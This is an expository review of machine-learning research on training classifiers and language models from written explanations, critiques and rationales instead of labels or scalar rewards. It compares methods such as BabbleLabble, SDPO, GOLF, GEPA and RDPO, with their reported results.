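1. *Parsing.* A program with 200 hand-written rule templates turns the explanation into a labelling function, a small program that votes on examples. This one votes "true" whenever "her husband" appears within three words of the second name, and otherwise abstains. English is ambiguous, so the parser keeps every reading it can find. Thirty explanations for the spouse task produced 156 candidate functions, of which only 10% were correct readings.
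2. *Filtering.* The system discards any function that mislabels the example it came from. If an annotator writes that "his wife" comes "right before" a name, one possible reading puts the phrase to the right of the name, and it fails on the annotator's own sentence. The system also removes functions that vote the same way on everything or duplicate another function. In the spouse task 19 functions survived, 84% of them correct.
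3. *Voting.* The surviving functions vote on thousands of unlabelled examples. "Anna Reed and her husband Tom opened a bakery" gets a correct vote from the Ridsdale function. "Anna Reed came with her husband and Tom Lee" gets a wrong one.
4. *Weighing the votes.* The system estimates how reliable each function is from how often it conflicts with the others, without using any true labels. Suppose a function that is right 90% of the time votes "true", and one that is right 70% of the time votes "false". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the example gets a 79% probability of being true.
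5. *Training.* An ordinary classifier learns from these probabilities. It can pick up patterns that no annotator mentioned. In a task about chemicals that cause diseases, it gave a high weight to the words "could produce a". This last step added 4.3 points of F1 on average.

The filter needs a label beside each explanation because it uses the label to detect bad readings. BabbleLabble therefore reduces the number of labels needed but doesn't eliminate them. Hancock and colleagues tested it on three tasks, with 30 explanations for each. The last column gives the range of label counts at which ordinary training on labels reached the same F1.

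| Task | Unlabelled examples | F1 with 30 explanations | Labels needed for the same F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these two people married? | 22,195 | 50.1 | 3,000–10,000 |
| Does this chemical cause this disease? | 6,667 | 42.3 | 1,000–3,000 |
| Does this kinase (a type of enzyme) act on this protein? | 5,546 | 47.3 | 150–300 |

Hancock and colleagues say explanations train classifiers 5 to 100 times faster than labels. This figure compares the number of explained examples with the number of labels needed. Collecting 30 explanations took as long as collecting 60 labels, so the time saving is between 2.5-fold and 5-fold for the protein task and at least 50-fold for the spouse task. There is no collection time for the disease task because its explanations were translated from Python functions that experts had already written for another project.

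The count also leaves out the labelled examples that the team used to choose training settings for both methods (2,796 for spouses, 773 for diseases and 1,011 for proteins). Including them reduces the saving to between 2-fold and 4.5-fold for spouses and at most 1.3-fold for proteins, though a real project could probably tune its settings on a smaller set.

Classifiers trained on 30 explanations also fell short of the best classifier trained on labels in every task. With 1,000 labels, the protein classifier reached 57.6, ten points above BabbleLabble. The explanations produced a mediocre classifier with little annotation effort, which may be all a project needs at first.

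Better parsing would hardly have helped, since a perfect parser, simulated by hand, raised the average F1 only from 46.6 to 46.8. The annotators' reasons were often poor rules, because a reason can be true of its own example and still generalise badly. One annotator explained a label by saying that "husband" came right before the first person's name. Read correctly, that rule was 13.6% accurate, while a misreading that substituted the second person was 66.2% accurate. The team searched for better rules that differed from an annotator's in a single element, and found one 57% of the time.

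### Looser matching

People also tend to explain an example more narrowly than a good rule requires. Rules that follow their explanations exactly are usually right when they apply, but they apply to few examples. *Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2019) describes a restaurant review labelled positive because "fair" comes directly before "price". An exact version of that rule misses "a fair enough price" and "reasonable price".

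The Neural Execution Tree replaces each yes-or-no condition with a score between 0 and 1. "Reasonable" counts as a partial match for "fair", and the score for a condition about distance falls gradually as the words move apart. Two conditions joined by "and", with scores $p_1$ and $p_2$, combine to $\max(p_1+p_2-1,\,0)$, so scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.7. The classifier then trains on the unlabelled sentences, with more weight on those with higher scores. On TACRED, a standard relation-extraction dataset, this raised F1 to 45.6, from 30.8 for the exact-matching method behind BabbleLabble.

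Wang and colleagues also compared explanations with the labels that annotators could produce in the same time, which the earlier work had not done. On TACRED, training on the labels gave an F1 of 30.4, about 15 points lower than training on the explanations. About 170 explanations worked as well as about 2,500 labels and took roughly a seventh of the time to produce. *Teach me how to Label* (2021), which used a language model instead of the hand-written parser, cites another system in which one explanation helped as much as 13 to 30 labels.

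On two sets of customer reviews, though, most of the advantage disappeared when the label-only classifier could also learn from unlabelled text. For restaurants, the scores were then 75.8 with explanations and 74.1 without; for laptops, they were 62.8 and 61.7. Experiments that give unlabelled text only to the method with explanations, as BabbleLabble's did, will overstate how much the explanations help, because some of the gain comes from the text.

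### Pre-trained models that gained nothing

*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) sorts the methods by how they use an explanation. It can be a *target*, which the model learns to generate, an *input*, which the model receives before it answers, or a *prior*, which makes training favour some classifiers over others. The film-review highlights and the labelling functions are both priors. Hase and Bansal list four studies that used written explanations as targets, and the models' labels did not improve in any of them. They thought inputs were more promising, but new examples arrive without explanations, so they trained a model to retrieve explanations of similar past examples and use them as input.

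The first experiment used an artificial task. Each example was a list of 20 numbers, and the label depended on whether one particular number occurred more often than another. The first two numbers in the list determined which pair to count, according to a key that the model didn't have. The explanation supplied the relevant part of that key. With 5,000 examples, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored about 62% without explanations and over 98% with them. With ten times as many examples but no explanations, it reached only 87%.

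Explanations produced no significant gain on three real datasets. The largest was e-SNLI, where people labelled whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each answer. With all 549,367 examples, accuracy was 91.4% with explanations and 91.1% without, a difference within the margin of error. On TACRED, doubling the labels from 5,000 to 10,000 added a significant 1.3 points.

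Hase and Bansal used TACRED explanations that Wang and colleagues had collected, so nearly the same sentences saved thousands of labels in one experiment and none in the other. The two experiments had very different starting points. Wang and colleagues had a weaker classifier and hardly any labels, and they applied every explanation to a large unlabelled corpus. Hase and Bansal had a pre-trained model, at least 5,000 labels and only 169 explanations. They suggest that a pre-trained model may already contain the information in an explanation, or may infer it from the examples.

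Another of their tests is relevant to the Moon-landing example, in which a single choice couldn't separate accuracy from length and warmth. They arranged the puzzle so that two features agreed on every training example, then gave the model the pair of numbers that determined the label. The model didn't favour the right feature, and scored about 75% on new examples, as it would by relying on both features equally. RoBERTa processed the explanation as two more numbers at the end of a list. A comment such as "B has the wrong year" can single out accuracy only if the model can already interpret it.

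### Explanations that give away the label

Zhou and Tan (2021), in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, wrote explanations for sentence pairs designed so that shortcuts fail. In one pair, "the psychologist by the programmers saw the essayist" implies that the psychologist saw the essayist, because the psychologist by the programmers "is still the psychologist". They trained one BERT model to write such explanations and another to classify the pairs given the explanation, using at most 16 examples for each sentence pattern.

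The combination always did worse than a classifier trained on labels alone. When the test sentences used unfamiliar words, 99% of the explanations from the plain BERT model mentioned people or places that weren't in the sentences. The classifier did much better when it was given the true explanations at test time, but many of them contain the phrase "we do not know", which occurs only when the answer is no.

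Their later system, FLamE (Zhou, Zhang and Tan, 2023), did raise accuracy. GPT-3 wrote an explanation for each possible answer, and a much smaller model learned to choose the answer after reading them. With 16 labelled examples per class, FLamE scored 84.3% on e-SNLI, against 78.6% for the best method without explanations. But when the team checked a sample by hand, only 45% of the explanations written for the correct answer supported it logically, although 95% contained wording typical of that answer. Replacing the nouns and verbs with unrelated ones changed fewer than 5% of the predictions. The small model was responding mainly to cue words, so its higher accuracy is poor evidence that reasons help. On a second dataset, GPT-3 with a few unexplained examples in its prompt scored 85.7%, against FLamE's 71.9%.

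This kind of leakage also complicates newer results. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025), explanations by GPT-4o raised accuracy on e-SNLI by 17 to 19 points over no explanations, and human explanations raised it by another 10 to 12. But human explanations in datasets like this tend to state the answer, and Hase and Bansal warn that in such experiments an apparent improvement in the model can come from people having already labelled the examples.

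### Explanations in prompts

Large language models can use explanations without a parser or further training. The user puts a few solved examples in the prompt, each with an explanation. Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* (2022), placing the explanation after the answer. Zhou and colleagues describe the improvement as marginal, even in a model with 280 billion parameters. Hase and Bansal cite the same result in the published version of *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2022) as one of only three cases they knew of in which free-text explanations improved performance on language tasks. The two descriptions are compatible if the gain was real but small.

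Later models show larger gains on some tasks. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations improved models' grading of medical papers more than extra examples did. With one example in the prompt, a human explanation beat a machine-written one, but five examples with machine-written explanations did best. In *FLEx* (2026), adding a few explanations to one baseline method raised a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's score on CounterBench, a test of counterfactual reasoning, from 72.1% to 87.0%. On school mathematics problems, where the model already scored 94.0%, the gain was 0.3 points. A half-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly worse on the mathematics problems with explanations than without.

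### Where explanations saved labels

The large savings came from applying each explanation to thousands of unlabelled examples. When Hancock and colleagues instead used their functions as extra features of the labelled examples, the average F1 fell from 46.6 to 37.1, and adding unlabelled text made no difference. A project that has already labelled most of its data would gain little from this mechanism.

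How well explanations work also depends on whether people can put the relevant features into words. Marriage often shows in a word such as "husband", which any annotator can name. The spouse task also put labels at a disadvantage because only about 8% of its examples were positive. A random sample of 300 labels would include roughly 24 married couples, while an annotator can explain how to recognise a marriage after seeing one example. This imbalance probably accounts for some of the hundredfold saving, and labels alone might have achieved part of it if the examples had been chosen more cleverly.

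The learner must also be able to use the text. BabbleLabble could only use explanations that fitted its grammar, and RoBERTa needed thousands of examples to learn to interpret the puzzle's explanations. Current language models can interpret ordinary explanations from the start, but they also contain more information about most tasks before receiving any explanation.

### Classifying from a description

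Because of that knowledge, a current model can often classify from a description of the categories, without labelled examples. The practical comparison is now between a written definition and a labelled dataset. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that takes a written content policy and a text and decides whether the text breaks it. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for new or changing harms, and for developers with too few examples to train a classifier.

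Fine-tuning on labelled data clearly outperformed prompting in *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), a study of German survey answers. A GPT model fine-tuned on labelled answers reached an F1 of 87, 16 points higher than with a few examples in the prompt. For some combinations of model and category, adding a description of the categories gave worse results than a plain prompt. Descriptions also depend on earlier labelling work. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) points out that annotation guidelines are the product of long refinement and are often incomplete.

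Good accuracy also doesn't show that a model is following the description. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) tested this by reassigning the definitions in three codebooks for political texts, so that a category's definition conflicted with its original meaning. The models rarely followed the new definitions, and fine-tuning made them rely more on the original ones. Retrieving similar labelled examples improved accuracy on the harder tasks, but classifying each text by its nearest labelled neighbours achieved much of the same gain without using the definitions.

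## Experiments that train language models on critiques instead of scalar rewards

If a chatbot dates the Moon landing to 1968 and someone replies that the year is wrong, the chatbot can usually write a better answer. Training on critiques is meant to make that improvement permanent. This is difficult because the model receives critiques only during training, while users expect a good first answer without having to provide one.

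Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_0$ the first attempt, $c$ the critique and $y_1$ the revision. During training, the model can draw revisions from $\pi(y_1\mid x,y_0,c)$, but users get responses from $\pi(y\mid x)$. Rewarding good revisions doesn't necessarily improve first attempts, because the model may only get better at using critiques. Critiques can also be used to train a reward model, but the policy then still learns from scalar rewards. More direct methods use critiques to update the policy itself.

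Most of the experiments compare a critique-based method with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, scores them, and gives each answer an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If every answer in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. With a 2% success rate and eight answers per group, this happens 85% of the time.

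### Revise and imitate

The oldest of these methods has the model revise its answers and then trains it to imitate the revisions. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) tested this on summaries of 100 Reddit posts.

1. InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, summarised each post.
2. The researchers wrote feedback on each summary.
3. InstructGPT wrote 20 revisions using the feedback, and the system kept the one closest in meaning to the feedback.
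4. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce that revision from the post alone.

The last step leaves the feedback out of the input, so the trained model can summarise without it. On 100 new posts, judges preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the benefit of the feedback is uncertain.

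The follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), used 5,000 posts and hired annotators. For each post, one annotator compared two summaries, wrote feedback on a third and then wrote an ideal summary, so the team could compare three kinds of supervision on the same posts. This time the models' summaries were measured against the annotators' summaries, which were much better than the Reddit users'.

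| Training data (5,000 posts) | Preferred to the annotator's summary |
|---|---|
| None (the model that wrote the initial summaries) | 22.5% |
| Initial summaries | 27.3% |
| Annotators' summaries | 28.9% |
| Revisions based on feedback | 31.3% |

With only 100 posts, training on revisions did no better than training on the initial summaries, so the earlier result was not reproduced. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that feedback from many annotators was more varied than their own.

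The team also trained a reward model on the annotators' preference labels, generated 64 summaries per post and kept the one with the highest score. This beat every fine-tuned model at every sample size, but it requires generating 64 summaries to produce one. Applying the same selection to the model trained on revisions raised its win rate to 50.8%, so in this experiment written feedback supplemented preference labels but didn't replace them.

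Feedback also accounted for only part of the improvement from revision. When the model revised its summary without feedback, judges preferred the revision to the original 59.4% of the time. Feedback raised this to 63.9%, and having a language model pick the best of five revisions raised it to 69.1%. In a separate test, picking the longest revision worked better than using the language model's choice, so some of the gain may come from the judges' preference for longer summaries.

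Smaller models could hardly use feedback. When told to remove particular words from a sentence, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters got 38.5% of the sentences exactly right, while a 6.7-billion-parameter version got 8.2%. Models of about the smaller size now follow critiques well enough that most of the newer experiments use them.

### Learning from the second attempt

Imitating only good revisions ignores what the bad ones could teach. Song and colleagues developed a more general method, RLTF-SD, which stands for reinforcement learning from text feedback with self-distillation. The model makes an attempt, receives a critique and writes a revision. Training then adjusts the probability of that revision as a *first* answer:

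$$\nabla = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(y_1)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x)\big].$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $b$ is the average reward of the first attempts. If $b$ is set to zero and $R$ is 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, the formula reduces to imitating correct revisions, a method that did worse in the paper's tests.

Setting $b$ to the average reward of the first attempts lets the model keep learning when good critiques make most revisions correct. If 20% of first attempts succeed, each correct revision has an advantage of 0.8. The usual choice, the average reward of the revisions, fails in this case. If 95% of revisions are correct, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain only correct ones. Every advantage in those groups is zero, so the model would learn nothing from them even if its first attempts were mostly wrong.

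An unbiased version would also multiply each term by $\pi(y_1\mid x)/\pi(y_1\mid x,y_0,c)$, because the revisions come from a model that had the critique in its prompt. This ratio is a product over tokens, so if each token in a 200-token answer is 5% less likely without the critique, the ratio is about 0.000035. Ratios this extreme made training unstable, and Song and colleagues got better results by dropping the ratio and accepting some bias.

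### Predicting the critique

Their second method, RLTF-FM (for feedback modelling), trains the model to write the critique $c$ of its own attempt $y_0$ at a prompt $x$, by adding the loss $-\log\pi(c\mid x,y_0)$ to the usual reinforcement-learning objective. Like Just and colleagues, who trained a model to write rationales, they hope this extra task will also improve the model's answers.

The studies that Hase and Bansal reviewed had also used explanations as training targets, but this didn't improve the classifiers' labels. Song and colleagues argue that critiques should help more here because rewards are scarce early in training. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of attempts succeed, it takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts to find the direction in which even one component of the weights should move. Their untrained model solved 0.1% of one kind of puzzle, so it would need about 1,000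 attempts, whereas every attempt receives a critique. Their formal analysis, which assumes that all attempts come from the untrained model, shows that predicting critiques changes the model's internal representation in directions that reward barely affects, but it doesn't prove that answers improve.

The experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using critiques written by Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. The scores below are for first attempts, made without a critique. They are percentages, except for the stories, which a language model rated from 1 to 10.

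| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Learning from the second attempt | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

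In the two-attempt version of GRPO, the model received the critique between attempts and earned a reward for each attempt. This is the fairest baseline for compute because it also includes second attempts and critiques. On two of the three puzzles, its first attempts were no better than those of ordinary GRPO, which is the clearest example of the absent-critique problem. On the third, Binary Matrix, the simple approach was almost enough.

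Learning from the second attempt worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, so the wording of the critiques mattered. But the critic had about 29 times as many parameters as the learner, and its prompt asked for concrete hints. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the smaller model learning what the larger one could already do. None of the baselines in the table trains the learner to imitate the larger model's own answers, a comparison that would have shown how much of the improvement came this way.

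*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) uses critiques as targets in robot control. A captioning model learns to describe actions, and training pushes the policy towards actions that the model would describe the same way as an expert's. The descriptions come from templates, and the finished policy runs without the captioning model.

### Re-scoring the first attempt

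Writing a second attempt takes time, and Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, found a way to avoid it. Their method, SDPO, puts the feedback $f$ into the prompt and recalculates the probability of each token in the original attempt. The advantage of a token $y_t$ is

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. Tokens that become less likely once the model has the feedback get negative advantages.

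In one of their examples, the model is asked to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$. It writes a range that ends at `n + 1`, which includes $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." If the model gave `+ 1` a probability of 80% without the feedback and 20% with it, that token's advantage would be $\ln(0.2/0.8)$, or about −1.39, while the advantages of most other tokens would stay near zero. GRPO would have penalised every token in the answer equally.

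The team tested SDPO on 131 competitive programming problems with Qwen3-8B, using error messages and failed tests as feedback. The model solved 48.8% with SDPO, against 41.2% with GRPO, and reached GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers. Re-scoring adds little computing time because it generates no new text.

However, the feedback also included a correct program whenever one of the model's other attempts at the problem had passed the tests. After 60 training steps, SDPO scored 39.9% with test output alone, 42.6% with correct programs alone and 48.3% with both. Test output alone was therefore no better than GRPO, but adding it to correct programs raised the score by almost six points. On science questions and tool use, SDPO had no written feedback, only the model's own correct answers, and it still beat GRPO by 70.2% to 66.6%. Part of its advantage must come from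 scoring tokens separately, which doesn't require a critique.

SDPO's performance also depends on how well the model can use feedback. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Mixing in GRPO's reward helped the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

### When every attempt fails

Critiques are most useful for groups of answers that all fail, since reward alone gives no signal there. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces GOLF, a method built around these groups.

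GOLF samples eight answers and obtains a score and a critique for each. It then puts the failed answers and their critiques into a single prompt, and the model writes eight revisions. If all eight original answers failed but a revision succeeds, the revision replaces one of the failures. With one success and seven failures in the group, the revision has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has −0.125. GOLF also rewards the model for revising well, so that later revisions improve.

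In a preliminary test of how much critiques help on hard problems, Huang and colleagues took 500 mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B had failed four times and gave it four more tries at each. The model solved none when the prompt included only a statement that the previous solution was wrong. It solved 27.6% when given critiques from Qwen3-235B, 18.8% when given its other failed attempts, and 30.4% when given both.

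For chat, the team trained on 7,500 user prompts. Qwen3-235B compared each answer with a reference answer by GPT-4o, then returned a win or a loss and a critique. Averaged over six benchmark scores, Llama-3.1-8B reached 50.2 with GOLF and 39.9 with GRPO trained on the same wins and losses. One of GOLF's six scores looks doubtful, because the results table gives 69.7 on AlpacaEval's length-adjusted win rate, 61% above the baseline, while the paper reports a gain of 12.7% in its training curves. With a 12.7% gain, GOLF's average would be about 47. Qwen3-8B averaged 69.3 with GOLF and 67.0 with GRPO.

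The paper's headline result is a 2.2-fold improvement in sample efficiency over training on scalar rewards alone, measured in training steps. On three chat benchmarks, GOLF matched the baseline's final score in 2.1 to 2.3 times fewer steps. But at each step it also generates a second group of eight responses, the revisions. If every prompt needs this second group, GOLF reduces the number of generated responses only about 1.1-fold. Neither figure measures how many human labels the critiques could replace.

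The critiques in these experiments differ by task. In chat training, the judge reads GPT-4o's answer before commenting, so its comments can include hints from that answer, although the instructions forbid copying. In mathematics training, the critique is just the correct answer, which is a label. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 58.5%, compared with 55.1% for GRPO, but written rationales did not contribute to that gain.

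On the programming problems that Hübotter and colleagues used, GOLF scored 47.7%, SDPO 47.5% and GRPO 44.1%. GRPO did better here than in the original SDPO experiment, so SDPO's lead over GRPO fell from 7.6 points to 3.4.

### A critic that writes

In tasks with many steps, such as customer service, a reward at the end doesn't show which step went wrong. Actor-critic methods therefore train a critic to estimate the value of each action. The critic normally outputs a number and learns from the Bellman equation, which sets an action's value equal to the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the number with text.

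1. Given the conversation so far and an action, the model writes a short prediction of what will happen and whether the task will succeed.
2. The next state arrives. The model writes a new prediction from there and combines the two into one description. Training moves the first prediction towards this better-informed one, as in the Bellman equation.
3. Using its prediction, the model writes a critique of the action.
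4. The model revises the action, and training makes the revised action more likely without the critique.

If an agent offers a refund before checking the customer's identity, a numerical critic might lower its estimate from 0.6 to 0.2. A critic that writes its feedback could predict that the refund will break company rules and recommend checking the identity first.

A single model does all of this with different prompts, so the policy doesn't learn from a larger critic. The descriptions used to train the critic include rewards, but the policy learns only by imitating revised actions. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with this method, GRPO, and PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm.

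| Model and task | PPO | GRPO | Written critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Twenty Questions | 17.2 | 18.4 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retail customer service | 31 | 32 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard mathematics | 52.3 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| QwQ-32B, Twenty Questions | 24.0 | 25.6 | 32.1 |
| QwQ-32B, retail customer service | 52 | 49 | 56 |
| QwQ-32B, hard mathematics | 73.4 | 71.8 | 72.7 |

Mathematics is a single-step task in this set-up, so predicting later steps can't help. The written critic should help most in customer service, but its lead there shrank from ten points to four with the larger model.

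Hong and colleagues also tested the critic separately by converting its critiques into success estimates and measuring how much of the variation in outcomes these explained. On retail conversations, the written critic explained 33% of the variation, slightly less than the 41% explained by a numerical critic trained on the same 1,280 conversations.

The critiques were more useful for revising actions than for ranking them. In a version that used them only for ranking, the model sampled several actions and learned from the one with the most favourable critique. Qwen2.5-7B completed 29% of retail tasks with this version, less than with PPO, and 42% when it revised actions using the critiques. For QwQ-32B, the figures were 51% with ranking and 56% with revision. This is good evidence that, at least for a model the size of Qwen2.5-7B, the content of a critique can be more useful than knowing only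 how favourable it is.

All the methods trained for the same number of gradient steps, but the written critic has to generate predictions, critiques and revisions as well as actions. However, a version of it that took half of each training batch from old conversations performed about as well with half as many new ones.

### Rewriting the prompt

Putting the lesson in the prompt also solves the absent-critique problem, because the prompt is still there when the system is in use. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does this without changing any weights. The method starts with a simple prompt and repeats the following cycle.

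1. It runs the system on a few training examples and collects the outputs, the scores and any text from the evaluation, such as compiler errors or failed criteria.
2. A language model reads all this and rewrites the prompt.
3. If the new prompt scores higher on the same examples, GEPA adds it to a pool and scores it on a validation set.
4. GEPA picks the next prompt to rewrite from those that are the best in the pool on at least one validation example.

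GEPA's rule keeps prompts that are good at different things. It gained 12 points on four tasks, while always rewriting the prompt with the best overall score gained 6.

One task was answering questions that need information from several documents. According to GEPA's prompt for the second search, the first document often covers only part of the question. For example, if that document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the next search should name the region. The table shows accuracy on all six tasks with Qwen3-8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, where a rollout is one run of the system on one example.

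| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

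GEPA performed better on five tasks with far fewer rollouts. The often-quoted figure of 35 times fewer comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Most of its rollouts were used for validation, which uses only scores. Between 79 and 737 rollouts per task provided the text GEPA used to rewrite prompts.

GRPO improved little on several of these tasks and ended with a lower score than the starting prompt on IFBench, so GEPA's margin is partly due to a weak baseline. The team also tried GRPO with full fine-tuning, instead of training only a small set of added weights, and got a similar result.

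The exception, AIME, suggests a limit, since skill at competition mathematics is harder to write down than a one-sentence rule about what to search for. Song and colleagues found a similar split when they tested Feedback Descent, which also improves text without changing the model's weights. It scored 8.25 on stories, well above GRPO's 6.83, but only 5.5% on Knights and Knaves, no better than the untrained model.

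Prompts have the advantage that other models can use them. The prompts GEPA generated for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score on the six tasks by nine points.

### Where scores remain

Every one of these methods uses a score or a check somewhere, even when the policy never trains on one directly.

| Method | Source of the critique | Use of scores | Compute compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
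| Revise and imitate | Researchers, later hired annotators | None from people; a similarity measure or a language model picks the revision | Cheaper in use than choosing among 64 summaries |
| RLTF, both methods | Qwen3-235B | Reward for each attempt | Close to two-attempt GRPO |
| SDPO | Test output and the model's own correct answers | Outside the loss, to identify correct answers | Same number of answers, plus re-scoring |
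| GOLF | Qwen3-235B, program checks or the correct answer | Reward for answers and revisions | Up to twice as many responses per step |
| Natural Language Actor-Critic | The model itself | Reward trains the critic | Same gradient steps, more generated text |
| GEPA | Evaluation output, interpreted by a language model | Scores select prompts | Far fewer rollouts |

Only revise-and-imitate used neither a reward nor a correctness check, and it performed worse than a reward model trained on preference labels. The reinforcement-learning methods support the claim that text adds to a reward. How much text saves is harder to judge, because most of these comparisons don't equalize both compute and the critic's knowledge. *MulFeRL* (2026), which trains on GPT-4o's critiques over several turns, controls budgets more carefully. It gives its SDPO baseline as many attempts and as much feedback as its reinforcement-learning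 baselines, and also tests SDPO without feedback.

Hübotter and colleagues came closest to training a model without a reward when they applied SDPO to individual programming problems so hard that the untrained model had less than a 3% chance of solving each within 64 attempts. Reward on such a problem is zero until the first success, so GRPO has nothing to learn from before then. SDPO used the error messages to update the model after each failure, and needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to have the same chance of finding a solution. It still relied on tests to determine whether a program was correct.

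## Experiments that add reasons to preference labels

Developers already have large sets of labelled preference pairs, so they can add a written reason to each label instead of collecting new pairs. The reason can come from a language model that is given the pair and its label, or from the annotator who made the choice.

### A loss that includes the rationale

Just and colleagues derive their training method from the joint probability of a choice and its explanation. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^{+}$, a rejected response $y^{-}$ and a rationale $e$, the chain rule of probability gives

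$$P(y^{+}\succ y^{-},\,e\mid x)=P(y^{+}\succ y^{-}\mid x)\;P(e\mid x,\,y^{+}\succ y^{-}).$$

The first factor is the Bradley-Terry probability, which DPO expresses through the policy's own probabilities. For the second, the team asks the policy why $y^{+}$ is better than $y^{-}$ and uses the probability that it writes exactly $e$. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a weight $\gamma$ on the new term completes the loss for rationale DPO (RDPO):

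$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RDPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y^{+})-h(y^{-})\,]\big)+\gamma\,\log\pi(e\mid x,\,y^{+}\succ y^{-})\Big].$$

The function $h$ is the same as in DPO. Setting $\gamma = 0$ recovers DPO. The chain rule alone implies $\gamma = 1$, but the main experiments used $\gamma = 2$.

RDPO's new term trains the model to imitate the rationale. At the start of training, the DPO term raises the log-probability of the preferred response with a weight of $\beta/2$, which is 0.05 at the common setting of $\beta=0.1$. The new term raises the rationale's log-probability with a weight of 2, which is 40 times as large. As the formula is written, then, RDPO is largely training on explanatory text.

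In the Moon-landing example, the policy would learn to make answer A more likely relative to B. It would also learn to write that B has the wrong year when someone asks it to compare the two answers. These two behaviours would be connected only through the weights they share.

The team took 12,000 training pairs and 512 test pairs from each of two public datasets, Orca and UltraFeedback, and trained models on 1,000 to 12,000 pairs. The main model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrote its own rationales. GPT-4o judged the results by comparing answers from two models at a time.

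### The threefold saving

The label saving comes from the Orca data, where models were compared with one trained only to imitate the preferred responses. DPO's win rate against that model levelled off at about 60% with 9,000 pairs. RDPO reached 60% with 3,000 pairs and later passed 66%, so it needed about a third as many labelled pairs to match DPO's best win rate.

That ratio is rough because it depends on where two fairly flat curves cross 60%, and each win rate has an error of up to 3 points. UltraFeedback doesn't provide a second estimate because DPO got worse there as the training set grew.

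In a direct comparison, RDPO trained on only 1,000 Orca pairs beat DPO trained on 11,000. This suggests that the model learned something general from the rationales, most likely to write shorter answers. On the Orca test prompts, the average answer length was 2,021 for DPO and 364 for RDPO. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 2,066 and 1,299. Many of the rationales listed conciseness as a strength, and GPT-4o was asked which response was "more helpful, harmless, and concise", so RDPO probably won some comparisons because its answers were shorter.

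The model may still have been right to learn to write shorter answers. Preferred responses in Orca average 784 characters and rejected ones 978, so the labels also favoured shorter answers, yet DPO produced long ones. The rationales may have helped the model learn a preference that was already in the labels but was not learned with DPO.

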